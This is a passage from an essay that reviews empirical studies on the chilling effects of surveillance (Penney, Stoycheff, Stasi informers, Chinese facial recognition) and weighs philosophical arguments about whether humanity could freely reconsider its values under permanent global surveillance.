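The privacy campaigner Alex Marthews and the economist Catherine Tucker studied Google searches over the same period. They asked people to rate search terms by how much trouble each might get them into with the government, or how embarrassing it would be if a friend found out. They then compared how searches for sensitive and harmless terms changed after June 2013. A general decline in searching would have affected harmless terms as well, so the comparison helps to separate the effect of surveillance from other causes.

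They estimate that searches for terms likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the version of the study and the terms included. According to Priceonomics, people in other countries cut back on personally sensitive searches, such as "gender reassignment", but Americans did not. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". The fall also seems to have been brief. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports Penney's observation that searches returned to normal after a few months.

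The data come from Google Trends, which measures a term's share of all searches, not the number of people who searched for it. Events other than Snowden's disclosures could also have changed interest in sensitive subjects more than in harmless ones. Tucker wrote in a note published by Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, that she saw many reasons to expect no effect, including that the disclosures might not have interested many people.

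Surveys suggest that most people changed their behaviour little. The share of German internet users who mistrusted how governments and companies handled data rose by nine percentage points between 2011 and 2013, but only a minority said they had changed how they managed their own data. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, about a third of Americans who had heard of the surveillance programmes said they had done something to hide information from the government.

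### Who keeps quiet

In a Pew survey reported in The Week's *Poll*, 86 per cent of Americans were willing to discuss Snowden's disclosures in person, but only 42 per cent of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about them. The survey does not isolate the effect of surveillance, since a post also reaches employers, relatives and strangers, and people were especially reluctant if they thought their friends disagreed.

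In *Under Surveillance* (2016), the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff described an experiment in which she reminded a random group of participants that the government monitors the internet. She then showed all participants a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes in Iraq, and asked what they thought most Americans believed about the strikes and whether they would give their own opinion. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, 255 people took part.

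The people who conformed were mainly those who approved of surveillance. When they felt monitored, they were more willing to speak if they thought they were in the majority and less willing if they thought they weren't. People who merely tolerated surveillance showed a similar but weaker pattern. This result suggests that trust in the government makes people more susceptible to chilling effects.

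This finding comes from only one fairly small experiment. It depends on a combination of feeling watched, approving of surveillance and believing that others disagree, which usually takes a much larger sample to measure reliably. Stoycheff also could not randomly assign people's views on surveillance, so supporters might have conformed because of some other trait, such as respect for authority. She also measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

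In a later paper, *Privacy and the Panopticon* (2019), Stoycheff and three colleagues found that reminders of surveillance made people less willing both to break the law and to take part in political activities. This supports the general idea of a chilling effect but does not independently replicate the finding about supporters.

If the finding is right, monitoring could do harm beyond silencing some people, because it could also make minority views look rarer than they are. Suppose that 30 per cent of people hold a minority view and that half of each side normally speaks up, so the minority makes up 30 per cent of the voices. If monitoring halves the share of the minority who speak, and the majority speaks as before, the minority's share of the voices falls to about 18 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind. Others who hold the view may conclude that they are more isolated than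 they are and fall silent too. Communication researchers call this the spiral of silence.

Penney has come to regard conformity as the main effect of surveillance. His earlier *Chilling Effects* described self-censorship as a force for conformity. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) argues that surveillance both deters speech and encourages conformity, because people who feel watched and are unsure what is acceptable say and do what they think others expect. His theory fits Stoycheff's result, in which people in the majority spoke more. It also means that counting posts could miss the problem, because people might talk as much as ever while expressing a narrower range of opinions.

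### No effect, and the opposite effect

Some researchers have looked for chilling effects and not found them. Penney cites an experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert in which the risk of having embarrassing behaviour exposed online did not make people behave less idiosyncratically. In other studies he cites, Facebook users knew the risks to their privacy and disclosed a great deal anyway. These studies concern embarrassment more than government surveillance, but they suggest that people do not always become cautious when others can see them.

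Being protected can also encourage people to speak. In *When Law Frees Us to Speak* (2019), Danielle Citron and Penney presented survey evidence that a law against online harassment would make women more willing to take part in online discussions. People who fear violent neighbours or online mobs may already be silent, so a state that reliably restrained their attackers could give them more freedom than it took away. But Citron and Penney asked about a hypothetical law that punishes harassers, and did not test whether women would speak more freely if the police recorded everything they said.

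### Trust in places the Stasi watched

Penney and Stoycheff studied reactions over minutes or months. East Germany provides evidence about the effects of decades of surveillance, including those that remained after the Stasi collapsed. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch compared places where the Stasi had many informers with places where it had fewer.

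The Stasi might have recruited more informers where people were already discontented, which would distort a simple comparison of counties. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a border between East German districts. These neighbours were presumably similar in most ways, but different Stasi district offices ran the surveillance, and some recruited more heavily than others. To exclude purely local reasons for recruiting, they used only the part of each county's informer density that they could predict from its district.

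A study of East Germany found that people in counties the Stasi had watched more heavily had persistently less trust in one another and in institutions after reunification. They also had lower incomes, less self-employment and higher unemployment. An earlier version of the study, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), also reported less social activity and more people moving away. Marcus Jacob and Marcel Tyrell had found a similar pattern in 2010 with a simpler comparison. In their study, a one-standard-deviation increase in informer density was associated with election turnout 0.6 percentage points lower and about 10 per cent less involvement in organizations.

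The Stasi study is better evidence of cause and effect than the Wikipedia study because it compares many districts instead of relying on one month. Its main weakness is that the districts may have differed in other ways. For example, a district whose Stasi office recruited aggressively may also have had harsher party officials, schools or courts.

It is also unclear which aspect of Stasi surveillance destroyed trust. The Stasi used people's friends, colleagues and even spouses to spy on them, and victims who later read their files sometimes discovered who had informed on them. A system of sensors and software might do less damage to trust between people because it would not rely on such informers. Bostrom's citizen panels would still involve other people, but they would be strangers to the person being watched.

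### Facial recognition and protest in China

The Stasi could not prevent the mass protests of 1989, but newer surveillance technology may work better. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments in China buy more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduce later unrest. The study combined 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog.

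Unrest leads officials to buy cameras, so places with more cameras may also have more to protest about. To deal with this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but not how many cameras officials have bought. Weather that favours protest led to less unrest in places that had already acquired more of the technology than in places that had acquired less.

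The study's figures for unrest come from an automated database of news reports, so a government that became better at suppressing news would also appear to have fewer protests. The study also cannot show why people did not protest. Some may have been afraid, and the police may have arrested others before they could organize anything.

The political scientist Xu Xu provides evidence for the second explanation in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021). Chinese counties introduced digital surveillance systems at different times, so he compared changes in counties that had just introduced one with changes in other counties over the same period. Surveillance increased spending on public security and arrests of political activists, and reduced the provision of public goods. Xu argues that a dictator who cannot identify his opponents has to keep everybody reasonably content, but one who can may find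 it cheaper to arrest them. The comparison would be misleading if counties adopted the systems just as trouble was beginning for other reasons.

Fear hinders change in a society's values about as much as arrests do, because both silence the people who would have argued for it. Beraja and colleagues also found that government purchases help AI firms innovate, so a government that buys AI to suppress dissent may keep getting better tools for doing so.

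### From partial surveillance to a lifetime of it

None of these studies examined anything close to the High-tech Panopticon. Wikipedia's readers could look things up elsewhere, and Americans who were wary of posting about Snowden could still talk to a friend. Even the secret police of the past watched only part of the population. *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) mentions files on a little more than a third. If every room had a microphone, people could not move a risky conversation somewhere safer, so the effect on speech might be much larger than researchers have measured.

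On the other hand, people might get used to being watched. In the Helsinki Privacy Experiment, which Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues reported in 2012, ten households agreed to live with cameras and microphones in their homes for six months while researchers logged their computer and phone use. The participants found ways to keep some things private, but gradually got used to the surveillance even if they disliked it. However, they were volunteers who could leave, and the scientists watching them had no power to punish them. People who are used to surveillance can also still be affected by it, since someone who has avoided a subject for 20 years may no longer notice doing so.

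Trust is the biggest unknown. If people believed that a global system looked only for weapons of mass destruction, they might have no reason to hide their politics from it, and the harm would be smaller than the Wikipedia and Stasi studies suggest. Stoycheff's experiment suggests that trust may not help, but it tested only 255 Americans' reactions to a fictional post, which is too little evidence to be conclusive. Trust may also depend on people not knowing how a system could be used. In an experiment by Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao, Chinese students became less supportive of the country's social credit systems when they learned that the government could use them for repression.

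The readers Penney studied, if they were reacting to surveillance at all, were reacting to news of it, since the NSA had been watching long before their behaviour changed. Cryptography that hides innocent people's data even from the authorities would therefore protect free discussion only if people believed that it worked. Most people cannot check a cryptographic proof, so they would have to rely on experts who could examine the system and were free to say publicly that it was unsafe.

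## Philosophical arguments: whether values could be re-examined under permanent surveillance

No experiment can show how a long reflection would go under near-complete, permanent surveillance, so most of the debate is philosophical.

### Why reflection might need safety first

Ord describes existential security and the long reflection together as designing a constitution for humanity. He says people usually manage risk by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an error that ends humanity, so lasting safeguards have to come first. After that, he argues, people should be fairly confident about what they want in broad terms before taking any bold, possibly irreversible step, such as redesigning human biology. Robin Hanson quotes this account at length in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), an Overcoming Bias post that attacks it.

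In interviews collected by MichaelA, MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable. He compares this to thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. By his figures, the Earth has at least half a billion years left, so 10,000 years is at most 0.002 per cent of the time remaining.

MacAskill would commit humanity only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as more knowledge, intelligence, empathy and time. He thinks it would be reckless to tell an obedient AI to work out what is right and then do it. He thinks AI systems could offer arguments, but people should make the judgements, or hand them over only gradually. He would accept disagreement in the end, so part of civilization might pursue art and ordinary flourishing while another part pursued pure bliss.

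Lukas Gloor doubts that survival does much to keep options open. He argues that the common case for survival, that it lets wiser descendants decide what to do, assumes careful and compassionate people will be in control, in which case humanity will already have avoided most bad futures. He was writing about preventing suffering, but the point also applies to surveillance. A regime that kept everybody alive but left incurious officials in charge would preserve few moral options.

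Ord guesses that "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" would make humanity safer than a world government, which might become totalitarian or lock in bad values. But if five people could make a dangerous pathogen, the bare minimum might include watching nearly everyone.

### Forbidden research and ways of life

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that an opinion the authorities suppress may be true or partly true, and that even a true belief becomes a dead formula if nobody may challenge it. He also wanted "different experiments of living", because people can learn the worth of a way of life only if somebody tries it. MacAskill similarly calls for a morally exploratory world that keeps its options open, according to *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, Reason's review of his 2022 book.

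A regime that prevented black balls would have to forbid some research. Ethical inquiry might not suffer much, since Aristotle could have learned that slavery was wrong without doing experiments, but people would need some of the dangerous facts to judge the regime itself. Bostrom mentions *The Progressive*, an American magazine that published secrets about the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s despite a legal challenge from the government. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that letting a few designated experts put subjects off limits allows the nuclear establishment to carry on as usual.

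Since Bostrom counts ideologies as technologies, a black ball could also be an idea. To stop every kind of black ball, a government would need the power to suppress any doctrine it expected to devastate civilization. Many European rulers once thought religious toleration would tear society apart, and they could have used that power to suppress the idea.

The main reply is that Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns. This limit would offer real protection if governments kept to it. For example, about three-quarters of Americans told the General Social Survey in 1987 that sex between two adults of the same sex was always wrong, far short of the 99 per cent Bostrom mentions when he describes weak preventive policing.

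The argument justifies surveillance only to prevent acts that nearly everyone condemns, but cameras that can stop a mass murder can also be used to stop forbidden prayer. Prevention also has to begin before the condemned act. Stopping someone from releasing a plague, for example, may mean intervening while they are growing cells, which hardly anyone condemns.

Mill thought the government's power to prevent crime was "far more liable to be abused, to the prejudice of liberty" than its power to punish, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. He still accepted some prevention, suggesting that sellers of poisons that also had innocent uses record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. This is fairly close to screening DNA orders, but very different from making everybody wear a camera.

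Under the High-tech Panopticon, people could try many ways of life, but they could not live unobserved. A religious community that considered constant recording a sin could not opt out. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) criticizes MacAskill for paying too little attention to conscience. Conscientious objection would be especially hard to accommodate under surveillance. An army can excuse objectors because other people can fight, but a surveillance system that excused them would give attackers an obvious way to avoid it.

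After a few generations of permanent surveillance, nobody would remember living unobserved. People trying to decide how much to value privacy could read about it, but they would have no experience of it and no unobserved community to visit.

### Unusual people in full view

Bostrom warns that surveillance could make people guarded and conventional, and could let a dominant ideology or an intolerant majority impose itself on every part of life, because people with unpopular beliefs could no longer hide in anonymity. Existing studies suggest that partial surveillance already has some such effect, though they disagree about its size.

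Some moral movements have begun in secret. In 1950, when homosexual acts were crimes in every American state, Harry Hay and a few friends in Los Angeles founded the Mattachine Society, one of the country's first lasting gay rights groups. They organized it in secret cells to protect its members. If the police could have enforced the law perfectly, the founders would probably have been in prison. Americans might then have taken much longer to change their minds about the law.

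Even a regime with no interest in people's morals might bother unconventional people more than others, because software designed to detect suspicious behaviour will tend to flag unusual behaviour. Suppose ordinary people each triggered one false alarm a year, and members of an experimental commune each triggered 20. An officer would check on each member about every two and a half weeks, which might discourage others from joining.

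Slight pressure of this sort could matter over a long period. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether moral progress might be a random walk, in which case a thousand years of reflection could undo a lucky result. He answered that good arguments influence what people believe, but called this "a weak force, unfortunately".

Suppose good arguments moved opinion one unit per century in the right direction, while chance typically moved it five units in either direction. After one century, chance would matter far more. After 100 centuries, arguments would have moved opinion 100 units and chance typically about 50, because random movements partly cancel each other. This would be a good reason to reflect for a long time. But if fear of standing out pushed opinion back towards convention by one unit per century, it would cancel the effect of the arguments, and waiting longer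 would not help.

Surveillance could also protect unusual people from violent neighbours, and Bostrom notes that it might reduce the need for harsh punishments and help people trust one another. These benefits would be much less likely if the government were hostile or a hostile party later won control of it.

### A government without rivals

Bostrom lists several political dangers of strong global governance. It could reduce useful competition and diversity among states. It would be further from ordinary people than national governments, so some might consider it less legitimate. Its officials might also become rigid or drift away from the public interest. Worst of all, if a harmful ideology or special interest group captured it, that could be "game over for political progress".

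The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* points out that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" the way East Germans did in 1989. In Overcoming Bias' *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson argues that weak government may have helped cultures improve by forcing them to compete. He expects stronger government to make some places much worse and others much better, with a large benefit in the long run. A single world government would lose much of that benefit if it imposed the same policies everywhere.

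The economist Bryan Caplan has studied how long such an extreme regime might last. In an extract published by Econlib (2005), he observes that the main totalitarian regimes were fairly short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China became much freer after Mao's death. To last, a totalitarian state therefore needs successors as committed as their predecessors. But if it has freer rivals, it must let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what those leaders learn may weaken their loyalty.

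A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate rises to 25 per cent if the number of independent countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1 per cent if the number does not fall. He also warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for creating such a government, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2008).

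These are guesses, as Caplan admits, but they show how dangerous a remedy might be. If a world government removed all the existential risk that Ord expects this century, someone who accepted both men's numbers would be exchanging a 17 per cent risk of existential catastrophe this century for a 25 per cent risk of very long tyranny over a much longer period. Many people would accept that, since humanity might recover from even a thousand years of tyranny. Caplan's 25 per cent may also be too high for the global governance Bostrom describes, which is narrower than a single world state.

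Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, could solve the problem of succession. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed description of almost any values perfectly, and to build institutions that pursued those values for at least millions of years. Computers can copy digital information exactly and check it for errors, and an AI official need not grow old or train a successor who might favour reform.

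Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, reply that this depends on a "dominant institution" with unchallenged military and economic power, which has never existed. Elections, individual rights and the separation of powers are meant to prevent one. Goldstein and Salib see no clear reason why people with many different values would agree to create it.

If the vulnerable world hypothesis is right, people who disagreed about nearly everything else might hand power to one institution because they thought the alternative was a man-made plague. Lock-in still wouldn't be certain, because they could divide the institution's powers and limit its role. But Goldstein and Salib's reassurance is much weaker if a black ball has frightened everyone.

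### The repeal problem

A regime might allow free debate, avoid capture and still leave people unable to act on what they decided. One can set out the argument in five premises:

1. The vulnerability is permanent, because nobody ever finds an affordable defence.
2. While the vulnerability is open, only surveillance of nearly everybody can prevent devastation.
3. After careful reflection, people might correctly conclude that such surveillance is wrong.
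4. People can freely re-examine their values only if they can act on their conclusions.
5. Acting on this conclusion would mean ending the surveillance, which would very probably devastate civilization.

If all five are true, people could debate the surveillance for as long as they liked, but building it would already have settled whether to keep it.

The case for permanent surveillance assumes that the vulnerability is permanent, and nobody knows whether this will be true of any future invention. A cheap defence would remove the vulnerability, but people would have to know that it worked. If a regime stopped every attack, a century without disaster would look much the same whether the surveillance was still essential or had been pointless for 50 years. For evidence, scientists could test a defence against harmless germs, and police could study how close the plotters they caught had come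 to success.

People living under permanent surveillance could not safely test life without it by switching off the system in one region. Bostrom's estimate implies about 80 willing attackers in a region with 1 per cent of the world's people, and others could travel there. Deutsch's guess implies an average of 0.8, with about a 45 per cent chance that the region would contain none.

The premise that only near-universal surveillance can prevent devastation may be false for many inventions. If controls on a few materials were enough, people who rejected the Panopticon could replace it with those controls. The premise is most plausible for something like easy nukes, whose ingredients are in every home.

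People who re-examined their values under permanent surveillance might conclude that the surveillance was wrong. Those who judge policies only by their results would rarely conclude this if the alternative was extinction. Others think everyone has a right not to be treated as a suspect, but many philosophers who believe in rights accept that a large enough catastrophe can override those rights. These philosophers might regret the surveillance and still want to keep it.

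People are more likely to reject surveillance if the danger is smaller. Suppose that without it, an attack would kill 15 per cent of the world's people about once every 500 years. After long thought, people might reasonably decide that watching everybody forever would be worse than the attacks.

Requiring that people be able to act on their conclusions is too strong as a general rule. People can conclude that ageing is bad before they have a cure for it, and they could still reflect on animals, art or the settlement of space while surveillance continued. In the repeal problem, the danger itself has removed the option of living both safely and unobserved, and abolishing the regime wouldn't bring that option back. But unlike a danger in nature, the regime has officials whose jobs depend on it.

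The repeal problem is less severe than it first appears. If the first attack would kill everyone, people couldn't safely end the surveillance, but they would also have much less reason to call it wrong. If humanity could recover from the disaster, people might have good reason to end the surveillance, and they could do it. In the 500-year example, ending it would devastate civilization, but most people would survive each attack.

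The remaining problem is who would decide whether to end the surveillance. Repeal would endanger even people who voted against it, so a carefully written constitution might require a near-unanimous vote. The officials who ran the system would probably also hold the secret evidence about whether the danger had passed. They could exaggerate the danger without meaning to, since they would be blamed far more for ending surveillance too early than too late. It would help to give independent scientists full access to the evidence, and to have a law under which the system expired unless those scientists agreed to renew it.

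### Whether a long reflection would ever end

Hanson objects to the long reflection whether or not there is a black ball. He says that many small choices are correlated and within a few decades add up to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. Cars, for example, reshaped whole cities without anyone choosing the overall result. He thinks stopping all such changes for centuries would require much stronger control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, enough to deserve the name "world government".

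Hanson also doubts that the people in charge would give up control. Citizens would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going indefinitely. For example, if 20 groups each had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing to end it, all 20 would agree only about 12 per cent of the time. Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, asks why people who had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop.

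Goldstein and Salib make a related argument about economic growth. At 3 per cent growth a year, the world economy would be about 370 times as large after 200 years. Growth on that scale would radically change society, so people would have to prevent the change in order to spend 200 years preparing for it. They wonder whether a long reflection would therefore require bans on AI development and on settling space.

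These critics are right about a reflection that tries to prevent every change that would be hard to reverse. Ord asks only that people be confident before taking steps that could permanently determine much of humanity's future. They could apply that rule to settling other stars while cities, customs and incomes kept changing. Governments could enforce it without watching everybody, because rocket launches are easy to see. Hanson's argument is stronger when changes are gradual. If parents altered their children's genes a little in each generation, for example, nobody could say which alteration had been the irreversible one.

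A regime that could catch almost any bioterrorist would already have much of the power that Hanson thinks a long reflection would need. This would make the reflection easier to enforce but also make his fear about its ending more realistic. The same officials would control both the surveillance and the reflection, which would give them two reasons to stay in power.

Waiting also does harm. Bostrom describes a "bleeding world", where people constantly lose something of great value. His examples include deaths from ageing and suffering that better technology could prevent. MacAskill thinks even a million years is a short delay compared with the future at stake. But that future would do little for people who died because their government postponed a cure for ageing until philosophers agreed about it.

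### Whether values would stay open without a regime

Defenders of surveillance can answer that rejecting it would not guarantee an open future. Extinction would end reflection permanently, and other events could lock in humanity's values without any world government. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for Forethought, the research organization where he works, MacAskill lists several such events, including space settlement, the first immortal beings and people's ability to modify themselves in lasting ways. In a summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he writes that such developments are fairly likely within our lifetimes, though he is not very confident.

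According to Crooked Timber, MacAskill argues that if some values are going to become permanent anyway, people should try to make them open-minded and exploratory. This is a sensible reply to anyone who compares surveillance with a future in which nothing goes wrong. It is strongest if the danger is extinction, because a disaster that killed 15 per cent of the world's people would be horrifying, but the survivors would probably still have many countries and moral traditions.

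After a disaster, people might be frightened enough to build a brutal surveillance state, so Bostrom suggests that a modest system built calmly beforehand could reduce the risk of tyranny. Suppose that without such a system there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will lead to a surveillance state built in panic, and that half of such states would become permanent. The chance of permanent tyranny is then 10 per cent. A calm system that prevented this would reduce the risk only if its own chance of becoming a permanent tyranny was below 10 per cent. It would have to be more than five times safer than the panicked version, because people would build it for certain, even though they might never have needed it.

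A regime intended to be temporary could also become permanent. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the way a short period of entrenched power can turn into a longer one. His example is a world government whose leaders entrench themselves. Suppose such leaders have a 50 per cent chance of losing power in their first decade. If that chance stayed the same every decade, they would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting a century. If they used each decade to halve the chance of losing power in the next, they would have about a 29 per cent chance of ruling forever.

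### Alternatives to doing security first

MacAskill's recent work gives less weight to reaching security first and reflecting only afterwards. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he argues that making the future good if humanity survives is roughly as high a priority as making sure it survives. He thinks making the future good is the larger and more neglected problem, though probably harder to make progress on. Forethought's *Better Futures*, which collects the series, suggests things to work on now, including better collective decision-making and AI that helps people deliberate.

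In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as only one version of a viatopia, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a future close to the best possible, whatever that turns out to be. He compares aiming for a viatopia to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know where to go. His provisional list of what it might need includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, a wide range of possible futures, and ways for better arguments to win over time.

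The list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. This again raises the problem of permanent power, because arrangements that enemies of reflection cannot overturn may also be hard for wiser people to change. In a 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill answers that society should lock in a process of deliberation that allows experiments, rather than a particular outcome. His model is the American Constitutional Convention of 1787.

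The convention is a mixed precedent. It created a constitution that later generations could amend, and they eventually did so to abolish slavery. But the delegates also barred any amendment that would let Congress ban the slave trade before 1808. They protected one of the worst moral mistakes of their time from correction for 20 years, even though some of them knew it was wrong.

Goldstein and Salib worry that the search for viatopia could justify a seizure of power. MacAskill's formal definition of a viatopia is a society with an expected value of at least 50 per cent of the best feasible outcome. Suppose a well-meaning group could try to seize power, with a 20 per cent chance of reaching 50 per cent and otherwise achieving nothing, while ordinary liberal government would certainly reach 45 per cent. The attempt would be worth only 10 per cent on average, but it would be the only plan with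 a chance of reaching viatopia. MacAskill's definition describes a good intermediate state and doesn't imply that anyone should gamble to reach it, but people who proposed a benevolent surveillance regime might still reason this way.

Another option is to keep markets and democracy and adapt them. Its supporters argue that liberal societies have been reflecting on their values for centuries, because voters and customers keep revising what they value. This approach avoids Hanson's static world and lets people discuss their values while they work on safety. But elections and markets cannot stop a pathogen that one small group could release. Liberal societies would still need some combination of monitoring and defence, and would have to decide how much monitoring they could accept.

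AI might speed up reflection enough that it would matter less whether people examined their values before or after surveillance began. Goldstein and Salib imagine an AI system that does the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour. If most people rejected its conclusions, a government could impose them, which would be illiberal, or let the AI argue for them like anyone else. They suspect that an AI limited to arguing might persuade few people. People would then still need time to think, preferably without feeling watched.

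Ord's rule about irreversible steps suggests that some reflection should come before security, since nobody might be able to safely repeal a surveillance regime once it was built. People would first need to agree on which dangers justified the regime, what evidence would show that a defence had replaced it, and who outside it could order it to close, but they could leave the meaning of life unsettled. A black ball technology might leave only hours or days to act, so they would have to reach this agreement before anyone discovered one.
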